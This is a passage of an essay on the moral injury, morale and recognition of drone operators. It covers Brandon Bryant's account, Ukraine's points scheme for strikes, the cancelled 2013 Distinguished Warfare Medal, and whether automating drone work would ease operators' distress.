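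Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator, told Der Spiegel in 2012 about a missile he had guided onto a house in Afghanistan. Just before it hit, he saw what he took to be a child walk round the corner. He and the pilot asked in the mission's chat window whether it had been a child, and someone they did not know replied that it had been a dog. Outsiders can't verify the story. If it is accurate, Bryant lost his peace of mind and also had no way to check a stranger's account of what he himself had seen.

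In a 2018 article for The New York Times Magazine, Eyal Press reported on a military survey of 141 intelligence analysts and officers involved in remote combat. About three-quarters had felt grief, remorse or sadness after a killing, many of them for a month or longer. Such feelings are not necessarily an injury, and most people would be more worried about an analyst who felt nothing.

According to Enemark, operators often take pride in protecting troops or civilians who are under attack, because killing to save lives in immediate danger is easier to justify than killing someone who poses no immediate threat. He proposes giving operators a formal right to refuse a strike, even after a commander has authorised it, if they reasonably believe that particular killing would be wrong. This right would go beyond the duty to refuse criminal orders and give some official protection to Orwell's freedom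 to hold fire. Enemark presents it as a moral principle and offers no evidence that refusing would spare operators distress.

### Ukrainian pilots

The American findings do not easily apply to Ukraine, where many pilots steer small drones from cellars and dugouts within range of enemy weapons. *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale* describes these pilots, based on secondary sources, as overworked and often cut off from other soldiers. They watch gruesome live images with little power to change what happens, and they lack the support of a larger group. There do not seem to be public illness rates for these pilots to compare with the American ones.

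Ukrainian units upload videos of their strikes, receive points for what they destroy or whom they kill, and exchange the points for new drones and other equipment. Some soldiers interviewed by the BBC in July 2025 found the scheme useful because it rewarded effective units and supplied them faster. Another complained that it came from a habit of turning everything into profit, even soldiers' own deaths.

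Awarding points for each enemy soldier killed comes close to treating the enemy as an object, even though a person picks every target. But Ukraine's scheme reportedly awards more points for taking a prisoner than for killing, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers. A pilot who spares a surrendering soldier for the points may not respect him, though the soldier would surely rather be spared for that reason than killed.

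### The medal of 2013

Ukrainian pilots face enough danger that few people would question their courage. American crews in ground stations have faced more doubt about theirs. On 13 February 2013 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for extraordinary achievements that directly affected combat, wherever the person was. It was meant particularly for drone operators and cyber specialists and required no physical risk.

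Panetta reasoned that people far from the battlefield could now change the course of a fight. Veterans' organisations and members of Congress protested, mainly because the medal ranked above the Bronze Star, which soldiers can earn for heroism in combat, and the Purple Heart, which goes to those wounded or killed by the enemy. Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, ordered a review and cancelled the medal on 15 April, before anyone had received it. He proposed a small device to attach to existing medals instead, and in 2016 the Pentagon introduced one with the letter R, for "remote".

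The protesters had a point about courage, since nobody in a ground station risks what a wounded infantryman has risked. But honour also depends on a soldier's judgement. An operator who tells impatient superiors that the figure on the screen is a child needs what Clausewitz called the courage of responsibility. The 2013 medal would probably not have rewarded her, because preventing a strike rarely counts as an achievement.

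Recognition affects morale as well as honour. *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale* uses a theory by the military psychologist Hubert Annen, which distinguishes willingness to fight under extreme conditions, commitment to daily service, and society's support for defence. Appropriate recognition and meaningful work strengthen commitment to daily service, while poor career prospects weaken it. A new weapon can also raise willingness to fight. When tanks first went into battle at Flers-Courcelette in 1916, they gave the Canadian infantry a sense of protection despite their many faults.

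The article concludes that morale depends less on the technology than on how an army introduces it and what stories people tell about it. Armies should therefore be cautious about using high morale as evidence that a weapon is good for soldiers, because a unit can be proud of a system that leaves its members almost no judgments to make.

### Whether more automation would help

Automation could relieve drone crews of much of their routine strain. Software that flies the aircraft and searches empty roads could shorten shifts. The Global Hawk figures suggest that shorter shifts would help even crews who never fire a weapon, as long as the air force did not also give them more drones.

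The strain of watching is harder to remove without losing knowledge of the target. Software could follow a man for a week and give the analyst a one-page summary, and she would never see him play with his children. She might sleep better, but she would know less about the person she was about to kill and have less reason to hesitate. Terminal guidance can have a similar effect in the last seconds. If the link fails, the pilot is spared the sight of the explosion but may never learn who was there.

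Operators can suffer moral injury even when software chooses the target, because moral injury can come from witnessing a wrong or failing to prevent it, as well as from doing it. An operator on the loop who hesitates for three seconds too long watches an attack that she could have stopped. She may blame herself even though she did not choose it, and an inquiry may make her the scapegoat.

Some people might still feel relieved, just as the weaker participants in Douer and Meyer's factory experiment felt less responsible when they had a better machine. But nobody knows whether a crew would feel that way after the machine had killed a family. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar crews with different degrees of automation for years, including after mistakes.

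An army can reduce drone crews' distress without compromising their dignity. It can shorten shifts, give crews time off after a strike, offer them confidential counselling and protect those who refuse to fire, while leaving the decision to fire with them. More automation would not obviously have helped Bryant. By his account, he had seen a child but someone else decided that it was a dog, and software could have made the same classification.
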